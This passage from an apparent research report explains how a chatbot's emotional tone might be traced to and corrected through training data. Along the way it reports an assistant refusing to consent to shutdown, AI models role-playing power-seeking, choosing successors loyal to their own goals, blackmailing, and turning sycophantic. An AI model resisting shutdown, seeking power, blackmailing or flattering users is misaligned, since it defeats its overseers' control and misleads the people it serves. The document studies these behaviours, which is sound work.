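The forum post raises the probability of the melodramatic reply the most, but it raises the probability of the plain reply almost as much. The love scene has less influence on the probability of either reply but more on which one the chatbot gives. As in the tone test, a study should average D over many pairs of replies.

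Adding up the influence on D of all the romance in a corpus gives an estimate of the genre's effect, and dividing by the number of tokens gives the effect per token. These sums can be badly wrong, even when every passage's score is right. Suppose 20 of the 25 melodramatic replies to deaths in the two-parameter example came from novels. Their scores add up to 0.8, so removing them should lower D by 0.8, but retraining without them lowers it by 1.61. Adding 20 more such replies should raise D by 0.8, but it rises by only 0.59. The estimates are off because each score assumes that the rest of the data stays the same, which isn't true when a whole genre is removed.

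Noise can also look like a real effect if only positive scores are counted. If a million passages each have an influence of 0.001 or −0.001 at random, the positive scores add up to about 500, while the net total is usually within 2 of zero. Anyone who counted only the passages that favour melodrama would find a large effect where there was none. Grosse and colleagues give a similar warning about their own calculation, which counted only positive influence. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive total, depending on the output.

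This concentration also makes it risky to estimate the total for romance by scoring a sample of passages and scaling up. For some outputs, the distribution that Grosse and colleagues fitted to the highest scores had an infinite standard deviation, so including or missing a single passage could change a genre's estimated total considerably. A study should report each genre's net sum, compare it with the sums for equally large random groups of passages, and check the largest differences by retraining.

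### What Grosse and colleagues found in large models

Before 2023, researchers had applied influence functions only to models with up to 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the Hessian one layer at a time, using much smaller matrices. In some searches they scored only passages that shared words with the output, and in others they scanned unfiltered text for dozens of outputs at once.

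Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* examines an emotional reply from an early Anthropic assistant. Asked to consent to being shut down, the assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed "living and learning". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the computer Hal seems lonely as its crew prepares to leave. Another top passage describes a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. A third, found by searching texts that share words with the exchange, is a dialogue between the body parts of somebody with chronic illnesses. The paper sums up the themes as survival instinct and humanlike emotions in AIs.

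In two other cases, the assistant played a dangerous AI, planning to make as many paperclips as possible in one and declaring that it wanted power in the other. The top passages for the largest model were almost all articles about the risks of AI. Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the replies in the training data and concluded that the model was imitating at an abstract level rather than repeating sentences. Explicit descriptions of how a character behaves could also teach a model to behave that way. An article about how sentimental chatbots are, for example, might teach a chatbot to be sentimental.

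The smallest model's results were very different. Its top passages for the shutdown reply shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", but were about subjects like Israeli coalition politics. For the paperclip plan, one top passage was the word "paper" repeated hundreds of times. Another was a forum post by someone who couldn't choose between two men, apparently included because it contained a list with dashes, as the plan did. If a study of a small model finds love stories among the top passages, they may be there because of their punctuation.

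Influence also depended on word order. A text that mentions the first president before naming George Washington affects the completion "George Washington", but the same facts in reverse order have almost no effect. A novel that describes a character's tears before revealing who has died might therefore receive a low influence score for a tearful reply to news of a death, even if the model learned from it. Grosse and colleagues note that this sensitivity to word order may be a limit of influence functions and not of training itself.

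The shutdown reply is the closest these methods have come to tracing an emotional tone, and the evidence that fiction contributed to it is suggestive. But the analysis tried to explain the probability of the whole reply, which is about an AI facing the end of its existence. The passage about Hal's loneliness could have influenced the reply through its subject, its emotion or both. Comparing the reply with an equally firm but unemotional refusal would have helped to separate the two effects. Nobody retrained the model without the passages, and the researchers could search only a fraction of the corpus.

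Grosse and colleagues analysed only pretrained models, although a larger, post-trained assistant had written the replies. Their results therefore concern how a model became able to produce a response, not why the assistant gave it. The selection hypothesis treats these as separate questions, so under that hypothesis fiction could be the source of a melodramatic reply without helping to make it the default.

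### Attributing to a concept

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that explaining a single reply draws attention to its incidental words. Their method uses a direction in the model's internal activity instead, like the directions for rudeness and sadness that other researchers have used to steer models. If v is the direction and a(x) the activity at one layer when the model processes text x, the quantity to explain is

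f(x) = v · a(x)

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", pointed to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

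Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned two models on datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. Removing examples based on Concept Influence scores lowered the models' "evil" ratings more than removing them based on ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20 per cent of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole dataset.

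A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each training text activates the direction, took 57 seconds to process 1,000 examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about 20 times as long. On the same hardware, a billion passages would take about 1.8 years with the simpler method and 37 years with Concept Influence. The simpler method sometimes failed when the training text was unlike the test, as with mistakes in school mathematics, but it did well on real assistant conversations. A model trained on the 5 per cent of conversations that this method rated safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and its "evil" rating was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the model trained on all of them.

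A study of tone could use a direction for melodrama, calculated from the difference in a model's internal activity between melodramatic and plain replies with the same meaning. Using the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues built instead would be risky. Those vectors come from short stories, so a ranking of training documents based on them could put novels first simply because novels resemble those stories. The researchers should calculate the direction from dialogues and check that unemotional fiction doesn't also score high on it.

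### Attributing a style

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, a method that starts from a model's output and estimates which training passages influenced it most. DABGO makes two copies of the model and trains each for ten steps, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then measures the loss of both copies on every training passage and treats the passages whose loss differs most between the copies as the most influential. This assumes that influence between an output and a training passage works in both directions.

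In their test of style, Berdoz and colleagues trained a small model like GPT-2 on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright works. The model continued a sentence from each author, and the researchers used several methods to find the training passages that had most influenced the continuation. To compare the methods, they trained the model for one more step on the passages found by each method and measured how much the probability of the continuation changed.

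| Method | Change with the top passage | Change with the top 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 43% | 43% |
| BM25 (shared words) | 76% | 104% |
| Gecko (similar embeddings) | 128% | 259% |
| DABGO | 98% | 471% |

Gecko did better with one passage, but DABGO did much better with 20. Berdoz and colleagues think this suggests that style comes from many passages together, whereas a fact may come from one. For four continuations, they also retrained the model without the passages each method ranked highest. Removing DABGO's choices made the continuations harder to predict than removing any other method's choices.

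However, the test doesn't fully separate style from subject. In the published example, the prompt comes from a novel about the American Civil War, and DABGO's top passage is a battle scene from the same book. More importantly for a study of tone, DABGO's score doesn't show the direction of the change. A passage that made a melodramatic reply less likely could rank as high as one that made it more likely. To trace tone, researchers would have to keep the sign of each change and compare the scores for melodramatic and plain versions of the same reply.

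### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

A chatbot's literary habits may have little to do with the novels in its training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and three commercial ones, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model responded 1,000 times to each of five versions of a request for a story, such as "Tell me a story."

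At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of these stories. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are occupations (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor), and the last is "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2 per cent of the stories. Claude gave 56 per cent of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The settings are gentle and old-fashioned, rather like the small towns in the GPT-4o-mini stories that Elkins discusses.

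Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the training data of OLMo 3. A classifier separated fiction from other text. The table gives occurrences per million words for some of the 11.

| Word | AI stories | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
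| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| mayor | 198 | 28 | 16.1 | 27.4 |

"Elias" is about 900 times as common in the AI stories as in the novels, so the models can't simply be reproducing the proportions of published fiction. Comparing the AI stories with amateur stories from Reddit gave similar results. The post-training data is a more likely source, at least for the names. "Elara" is 90 times as common in the post-training data as in the fiction from the pretraining data. The evidence is weaker for "lighthouse", which is only about twice as common, and "keeper" is rarer.

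OLMo's post-training data contains 78,958 stories, and about 3,000 of them include at least one of the 11 words. These 3,000 make up fewer than one in a million of the documents used to train the model. The proportion of stories that include the words rises from 3.0 per cent in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0 per cent in preference tuning and 10.9 per cent in reinforcement learning, although about two-thirds of the stories with these words are in the fine-tuning data.

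"Elias" is 46 times as common in the AI stories as even in the post-training fiction, so something must have amplified it. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction, and some of it is sexual or crude. If training pushes a model away from most of the stories in its data, a harmless lighthouse keeper may be among the few options left. Training would then have produced the habit by filtering out other stories, and the small dataset would matter mainly because it contained safe ones.

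The study can't confirm this, because its only evidence is word counts. Nobody calculated influence scores or retrained OLMo without the 3,000 stories. For preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the preferred story. Preference tuning trains a model on the difference between the two stories in a pair, so if Elias is just as common in the rejected stories, these pairs wouldn't make the model more likely to use the name. The training data of the other three models is also secret, although Hamilton and Mimno think those models probably used the same preference data.

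Still, the results make it plausible that a literary-sounding habit can come from a small dataset used late in training, even when the pretraining corpus contains a vast amount of fiction without that habit. A phrase like "my heart is shattered for you" could originate the same way. This would be easy to check by counting such phrases in the chatbot's replies, in romance novels, in the rest of the pretraining data, and in the preferred and rejected replies in the preference data. Romance would remain a plausible source if the phrases were common there and equally common in preferred and rejected replies. If they were much more common in the preferred replies, the preference data would be the first place to look.

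### How accurate the scores are

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested data attribution methods that follow the whole course of training instead of using only the final parameters. They left one example out of one training step, completed the training, and measured the true effect on the model's loss. They then calculated the correlation between the ranking of examples by true effect and the ranking by estimated effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

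Most methods of this kind assume that each training step follows the gradient directly. But language models usually train with AdamW, which carries over momentum from earlier steps and rescales the step for each parameter. Deng and colleagues developed a corrected method that accounts for AdamW.

| Model and training text | Learning rate | Standard method | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
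| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions and answers | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions and answers | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The correction helps a lot, but at the higher learning rate the ranking for Llama is still poor. Errors also grow with the number of training steps between an example and the end of training. This is a serious problem for the question about romance. Novels are usually spread through pretraining and preference data comes near the end, so the estimates would be least reliable for the novels, and a comparison between the two sources could easily favour the wrong one. The figures don't apply directly to Grosse and colleagues' method, which uses only the final parameters. They also don't apply directly to sums over a genre, where some errors may cancel out.

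Different methods also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, embeddings and shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination. In one test, they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65 per cent only between methods based on embeddings and those based on shared words.

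Even the high scores may overstate the agreement. The test fits a separate prediction rule for each output, and that rule can reverse the order, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would get a perfect score. In a study of tone, a reversed ranking would list the passages that discourage melodrama as the ones that encourage it.

In individual examples, Schoenegger and Roth found that BM25 often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, while gradients and embeddings more often matched documents with a similar structure or task. They conclude that shared words alone may be a weak basis for tracing what a model learned from instructions. A text search is therefore a poor substitute for influence scores, and using one to choose which documents to score could leave out the most important ones. None of the five datasets tested emotional tone, so nobody knows which family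 of methods would trace it best.

None of these studies traced a chatbot's emotional tone to romance fiction, and perhaps no study has. OLMo 3 would be a good model for a first attempt because its training data is public. Researchers could take equal samples of romance, other fiction, pet forums and self-help pages, and calculate each sample's influence on D in the base model using at least two families of methods. They would need to analyze the post-training data separately. Grosse and colleagues explain that influence functions are harder to apply to fine-tuning because the result of fine-tuning depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. No method yet reliably compares the influence of a novel with that of a preference pair.

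The researchers should then test the scores with a small version of the continued-training experiment suggested earlier. One copy of the base model would train on the highest-scoring romance passages, one on random romance passages, and one on high-scoring passages from other genres. If D rises no more with the high-scoring romance than with the random romance, the scores haven't identified which passages matter. If D rises as much with the passages from other genres as with the high-scoring romance, melodramatic writing is a better explanation than romance.

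## Changing the data to change the tone

If a developer suspects that certain documents make a chatbot melodramatic, rewriting them or adding better examples may work better than deleting them, as it usually has in experiments on other traits. Developers can also train on the documents less often, label text by type, or place chosen text near the end of pretraining. The experiments concern toxicity, refusals and harmful decisions. None measured how a chatbot consoles anyone, so applying their results to tone requires some argument.

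### Removing a genre, or using less of it

A developer can remove romance fiction by running a genre classifier over the corpus, deleting the pages it flags and replacing them with other text. But the classifier misses some novels, and a lot of emotional writing isn't in novels. Suppose melodramatic phrases occur 2,000 times per million words in romance, 300 times in comment sections and forums, and 100 times in personal blogs. Those rates are invented, but Wettig and colleagues measured the shares of forums and blogs in unfiltered web text at 8.3 and 22.9 per cent. If romance makes up 0.5 per cent of that text, it supplies about 17 per cent of the three sources' melodramatic phrases. Removing the 80 per cent of romance that a classifier finds would then remove only 14 per cent of those phrases.

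Filtering can work well on narrow technical knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the resulting models on 300 million tokens of expert-labelled papers on the subject. The filtered models learned some of the material but still did noticeably worse on an exam than an unfiltered model. A model can't work out a laboratory procedure from ordinary English. Melodrama, by contrast, mostly combines common words such as "heart" and "shattered", so a model could produce it after reading very few love stories.

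The closest experiment on a behavioural trait is by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text and replaced it by repeating other documents. They then gave each model short scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful action, such as making a successor loyal to its developers' specification or to the model's own goals. The base model trained on unfiltered text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time, and the one trained on filtered text 31 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so 45 per cent is weak evidence of a harmful tendency, but the difference between the two models is substantial. After post-training, the filtered model averaged 48 per cent on seven ability benchmarks, and the unfiltered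 one 49 per cent.

That drawback is small, but removing text matters more to a developer with plenty of computing power and too little data, who has to repeat the remaining documents more often. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) studies this situation.

Developers can use less of a genre by sampling it less often during training. In the earlier invented example of romance and pet forums, romance had 17 per cent of the two sources' weight for the dog message. Sampling romance half as often would lower that to 9 per cent. The change takes one line in a configuration file, but it has no effect until somebody pretrains the model again. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

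### When unwanted text helps

Keeping some of an unwanted genre in the training data may be better than removing it all. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, the study that added 4chan posts to the training data of a small OLMo model, found that the base model became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose to 20 per cent, but that several methods of reducing toxicity then worked better. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

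| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Strong steering away from toxicity made the 10 per cent model worse at predicting ordinary web text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised it only to 2.65. The benefit is negligible for supervised fine-tuning but large for preference tuning.

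The proposed explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so their directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, the study defines its entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples of the rare features. Suppose the directions for melodrama and sorrow have an overlap of 0.8. Removing one unit of melodrama would then also remove 0.8 units of sorrow, and the chatbot might answer a bereaved dog owner coldly. With less overlap, a developer could reduce melodrama with less effect on sorrow.

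The experiment gives a reason to keep some love stories in the training data, but only a weak reason to add more. Its clean corpus contained very little toxic text, whereas an ordinary corpus already contains plenty of strong feeling from forums, blogs and lyrics, so extra romance is unlikely to help much. The 10 per cent optimum was also found for toxic text in a 1-billion-parameter model, so finding the best share of romance would take a separate experiment.

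### Rewriting documents and replies

A developer can have a language model rewrite a passage instead of deleting it. The rewrite can tone the language down, so that "her heart shattered into a thousand pieces" becomes "she was badly upset". Or it can keep the outburst and add context, such as a friend who finds it theatrical and asks what actually happened. The second approach preserves more of what the passage could teach a model about people.

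Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested the second approach on harmful text. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model was trained only on safe text. For the others, training also included example refusals and harmful passages that a language model had rewritten to explain the danger, starting 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the way through. With ordinary sampling, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the base models, and those given the added material from 20 or 60 per cent were the safest. Rewriting did not obviously reduce ability, since the model given the added material from the start averaged 37.2 per cent on benchmarks and the one trained only on safe text averaged 36.1.

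Rewriting a whole genre takes a lot of compute. Romance might make up about 50 billion tokens of a 10-trillion-token corpus, more than four times the 11 billion synthetic tokens that Tice and colleagues generated. The rewritten novels would also pick up the style of the model that rewrote them, which could replace melodrama with chatbot prose.

Rewriting the replies used in fine-tuning is much cheaper, and the evidence for it is better. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to rank fine-tuning examples by their effect on abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). They deleted the selected examples, counted them twice, or kept the questions and replaced the answers. Each change affected 2.5 per cent of the data, and they retrained each of four open models from the same starting point, with the examples in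 the same order.

Deleting or double-counting examples had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way. Rewriting the answers as abstentions consistently made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as confident answers made the models abstain less. A test on refusing harmful requests gave a similar result. The original model scored 0.792 on one benchmark. Deleting the examples that supposedly weakened refusal lowered the score slightly to 0.784. Rewriting the most helpful examples as refusals raised it to 0.880, while rewriting them as compliant answers lowered it to 0.334.

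The choice of examples mattered less for weakening a habit than for strengthening one, at least on that benchmark. Rewriting random examples as compliant answers lowered the score to 0.346, almost as far as rewriting the selected ones did. Selection made more difference on another benchmark, HarmBench (0.416 against 0.631). A developer who wants less melodrama could therefore start by rewriting a random sample of emotional replies, and calculate influence scores only if that fails.

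Luo and colleagues say their method suits behaviours with clear rewriting targets. Tone fits only partly, because "My heart is absolutely shattered for you!" has an obvious plainer version, but the right strength of feeling depends on the user, whereas a question either has a reliable answer or doesn't. Rewriting can also overcorrect. When examples were rewritten as refusals, the model's score halved on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous, although its score on another set of harmless requests improved. A chatbot trained on toned-down condolences could become flat about a wedding, so researchers should also test it on good news.

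How well the data is rewritten matters as much as whether it is rewritten at all. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical problems. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the values it wants Claude to have. The trained model made harmful decisions in about 1 per cent of later tests. When the researchers skipped that step, the model did so in 19 per cent, only slightly better than the original model's 22 per cent.

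### Labelling text by type

Labels let a model be trained on melodramatic text without writing that way by default. During pretraining, each document carries a label such as "melodrama: high" or "melodrama: low". When the chatbot is in use, its prompt begins with the low label. In the formula for mixed corpora, the label changes p(g | m), the weight of each kind of text for a given message, without removing any of the text.

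*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* compared two such schemes for toxicity. One attached a score to each text, and the other attached a sentence saying whether the text was toxic. On the test in the table above, the score reduced the toxicity of a model trained without 4chan text from 41.4 to 22.0 and the sentence reduced it to 19.0, whereas a prompt alone reduced it to 32.1. But on a second test, which uses unfinished texts chosen to draw out toxic endings, the score reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and the sentence only to 30.1. A strongly worded opening apparently outweighs a label, so an anguished message from a user might also outweigh a label like "melodrama: low".

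Sam and colleagues used labels differently, scattering a special marker through harmful documents so that the model learned to expect it when text was turning harmful. While writing, the model generated several continuations at once, and a search procedure discarded those in which the marker became likely. This worked best when labelling began at the start of pretraining. The same procedure could discard melodramatic continuations, but it requires more computation for every reply. It also depends on a classifier that can recognise melodrama in billions of documents, and none of the measures discussed so far has been shown to do this.

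### Adding examples, and adding them late

In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues generated articles, textbook chapters, transcripts and stories about AI systems facing decisions like those in their test questions. The documents made up about 1 per cent of the training tokens. One set showed acceptable decisions and another showed harmful ones. The held-out questions in the table had no matching documents.

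| Pretraining text | Harmful choices, questions with matching documents | Harmful choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The advantage remained after post-training on more than 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When the system prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model. The added documents lowered the average ability score by 2 to 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so some of that loss could be due to chance.

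For tone, the equivalent would be articles and transcripts about an assistant that answers bereaved people warmly and plainly. Two other results from the study make it less certain that this would work. The closest the researchers came to measuring tone was testing the models on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes neuroticism, or proneness to distress, and the added documents hardly changed those scores. Stories also worked much less well than the main documents. The researchers tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, among them *Huckleberry Finn*, and nearly 29,000 shorter stories about a virtuous character. They suggest that stories did worse because many of the tokens in fiction go to plot and scenery. The main documents also resembled the test questions far more closely than the stories did, which may explain most of the gap.

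This option takes much less compute if the chosen text is added late in training. Tice and colleagues took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them good examples. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the 550 billion tokens the model had already processed. At the same rate, the extra training would take about 40 chip-hours, compared with 20,000 for the original training. After post-training, this model chose the harmful action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model that had seen eleven times as many good examples spread throughout its training. A developer could therefore try several collections of emotional text on one base model before starting a full run.

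### Anthropic's proposal

In their April 2026 study of emotion vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic propose favouring pretraining text that shows "healthy emotional regulation, resilient responses to adversity, and balanced emotional expression". They think this might work better if some of the text is about AI characters, or about Claude itself. They didn't test the idea, and they say they are highly uncertain about what works in this area.

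The researchers suggest changing the data partly because the alternatives carry risks. Penalising a model for expressing distress might teach it to hide its internal representation of distress rather than remove it. Simply making a model more positive is also risky. Strengthening the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsher. The researchers suggest aiming for the manner of a trusted adviser, who can disagree warmly.

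A month later, *Teaching Claude Why* reported something close to a trial. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, that showed good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, handled self-criticism and stayed composed in difficult conversations, and the narration described their thoughts. Adding these stories to other documents about Claude's values reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues measured harmful decisions rather than tone, and they don't know whether the psychological content was responsible, since any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have had the same effect.

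Their result looks inconsistent with the failure of stories in *Alignment Pretraining*. The difference may be due to the narrated reasoning, the larger models, or the fact that Kutasov and colleagues added their stories to documents that already described the character. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

A direct test of the proposal could use five copies of one open base model. Each copy would train on the same number of additional tokens and then go through identical post-training.

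| Additional text | What comparing it with the first row would test |
|---|---|
| Stories about AI characters who regulate their emotions well | |
| The same stories with human characters | Whether AI characters matter |
| Stories about kind, ethical AI characters, with no emotional difficulty | Whether emotional regulation matters |
| Stories about AI characters who are overwhelmed by emotion | Whether healthy examples differ from emotional text in general |
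| More of the original pretraining mixture | Whether any of the stories matter |

Researchers would give each finished chatbot the messages about grief, anger, distress and love, the mistaken beliefs that test sycophancy, and the repeated criticism that distressed Gemma. They should also record its emotion vectors. If the first copy writes calmly while its "desperate" vector is as active as the last copy's, the stories have changed the model's expression more than its internal representations. Each row would need several random seeds.

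### What curation cannot do

Careful pretraining can't guarantee a tone, because later training can cancel or reverse its effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the base model trained on extra examples of harmful AI made the most harmful choices. But after all the models had the same post-training, it made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered model. Like the 4chan result, this suggests that exposure to a behaviour during pretraining can make it easier to train away. Testing only the base model would therefore have been misleading about the data's effect on the finished chatbot.

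Curation also can't stop a prompt from eliciting a tone the model has learned. A user can ask for a condolence letter in the style of a Victorian melodrama, and an app developer can write a system prompt for a lovesick companion. Both requests may be legitimate. Making such replies impossible would require removing the model's ability to write melodrama, which is impractical because emotional language is so widespread.

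Even if changing the pretraining data were practical, the model might understand people less well. *Whether, Not Which* found that post-training rearranges a model's representation of emotion without creating it, so post-training may not fill a gap left by pretraining. Similarly, in the toxicity study, models trained on more 4chan text became better at recognising toxic language. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity also improved, though only by about one percentage point on average when a quarter of the corpus was 4chan text. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI, the model's answers to questions about an AI's personality moved closer to random.

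Removing emotional text from the training data could make a chatbot worse at judging whether a user is in danger. Someone who writes "I'm dying inside, there is nothing left for me" may be quoting a song, exaggerating about a break-up or in danger. A model needs to be trained on a good deal of exaggerated emotional writing to tell these apart. Nobody appears to have tested whether removing such text weakens this ability, and a developer who plans to remove it should test that first.

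### From a fault to a remedy

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a strange verbal habit through its own training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI got its first good clue when it split the replies by personality setting. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5 per cent of all replies but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", or about 78 times the rate in other replies.

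The investigators then compared replies to the same training tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward meant to encourage the nerdy style scored the replies with those words higher in 76.2 per cent of datasets. Filtering fantasy novels out of the pretraining data would not have removed this reward. The habit had spread to replies generated without the nerdy setting, and a search found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. Because GPT-5.5 was already in training, OpenAI also added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of its coding tool.

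The same order of work suits emotional faults, because it starts with the cheapest checks:

1. *Confirm the fault.* Count it over a few hundred replies to varied messages, and compare the rate with human replies and with an earlier version of the chatbot.
2. *Change the prompt.* Remove the system prompt, then try other personality settings. If the fault disappears, edit the prompt and stop.
3. *Look at the conversation.* Compare first replies with later ones, and hide the chatbot's earlier replies. If the fault fades, the chatbot is building on its own emotional language.
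4. *Compare checkpoints.* Give the base model and each later checkpoint the same messages in the same format, and find the stage at which the fault appears or grows.
5. *Search that stage's data.* For supervised fine-tuning, count the fault in the example replies. For preference tuning, count it in both the preferred and the rejected replies. For reinforcement learning, compare the rewards of similar replies with and without it.
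6. *Turn to pretraining last.* If the base model already has the fault, try preference tuning first. If that fails, train briefly on chosen documents, and pretrain again only if the brief training helps but not enough.

Developers can correct an unwanted tone at a different training stage from the one that caused it. If the tone came from novels in the pretraining data, training on preference pairs may still be the easiest way to change it, as long as the developer accepts that a prompt could bring it back.

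| Fault | Test most likely to locate it | If the test is positive | Cheapest remedy to try after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrought sympathy | Score grief replies at every checkpoint | Melodrama rises at preference tuning | New pairs in which the plainer of two equally kind replies wins |
| Stock phrases | Count each phrase in the replies and in the data for each stage | The phrase is more common in preferred or highly rewarded replies | Correct the reward or the pairs, and rewrite the phrase in example replies |
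| Spirals of self-reproach | Reject the chatbot's answers repeatedly, with and without its earlier replies in view | Distress grows only when it can see those replies | A few hundred pairs of calm and distressed replies |

Two of these rows have precedents. Soligo and colleagues nearly eliminated Gemma's expressions of distress with 280 pairs, and Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse keepers are like a stock phrase, but on a larger scale. The remedy for overwrought sympathy is untested. If raters like melodrama, the new pairs will conflict with the existing ones, and the developer will also have to change the instructions to raters.

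After any remedy, the developer should rerun the original grief test, along with messages about good news, mistaken beliefs and real danger, and a request for one deliberately melodramatic letter. The additional tests check whether the remedy has also damaged useful abilities, since a chatbot could pass the grief test but no longer be able to write the letter or recognize that a user is in danger.
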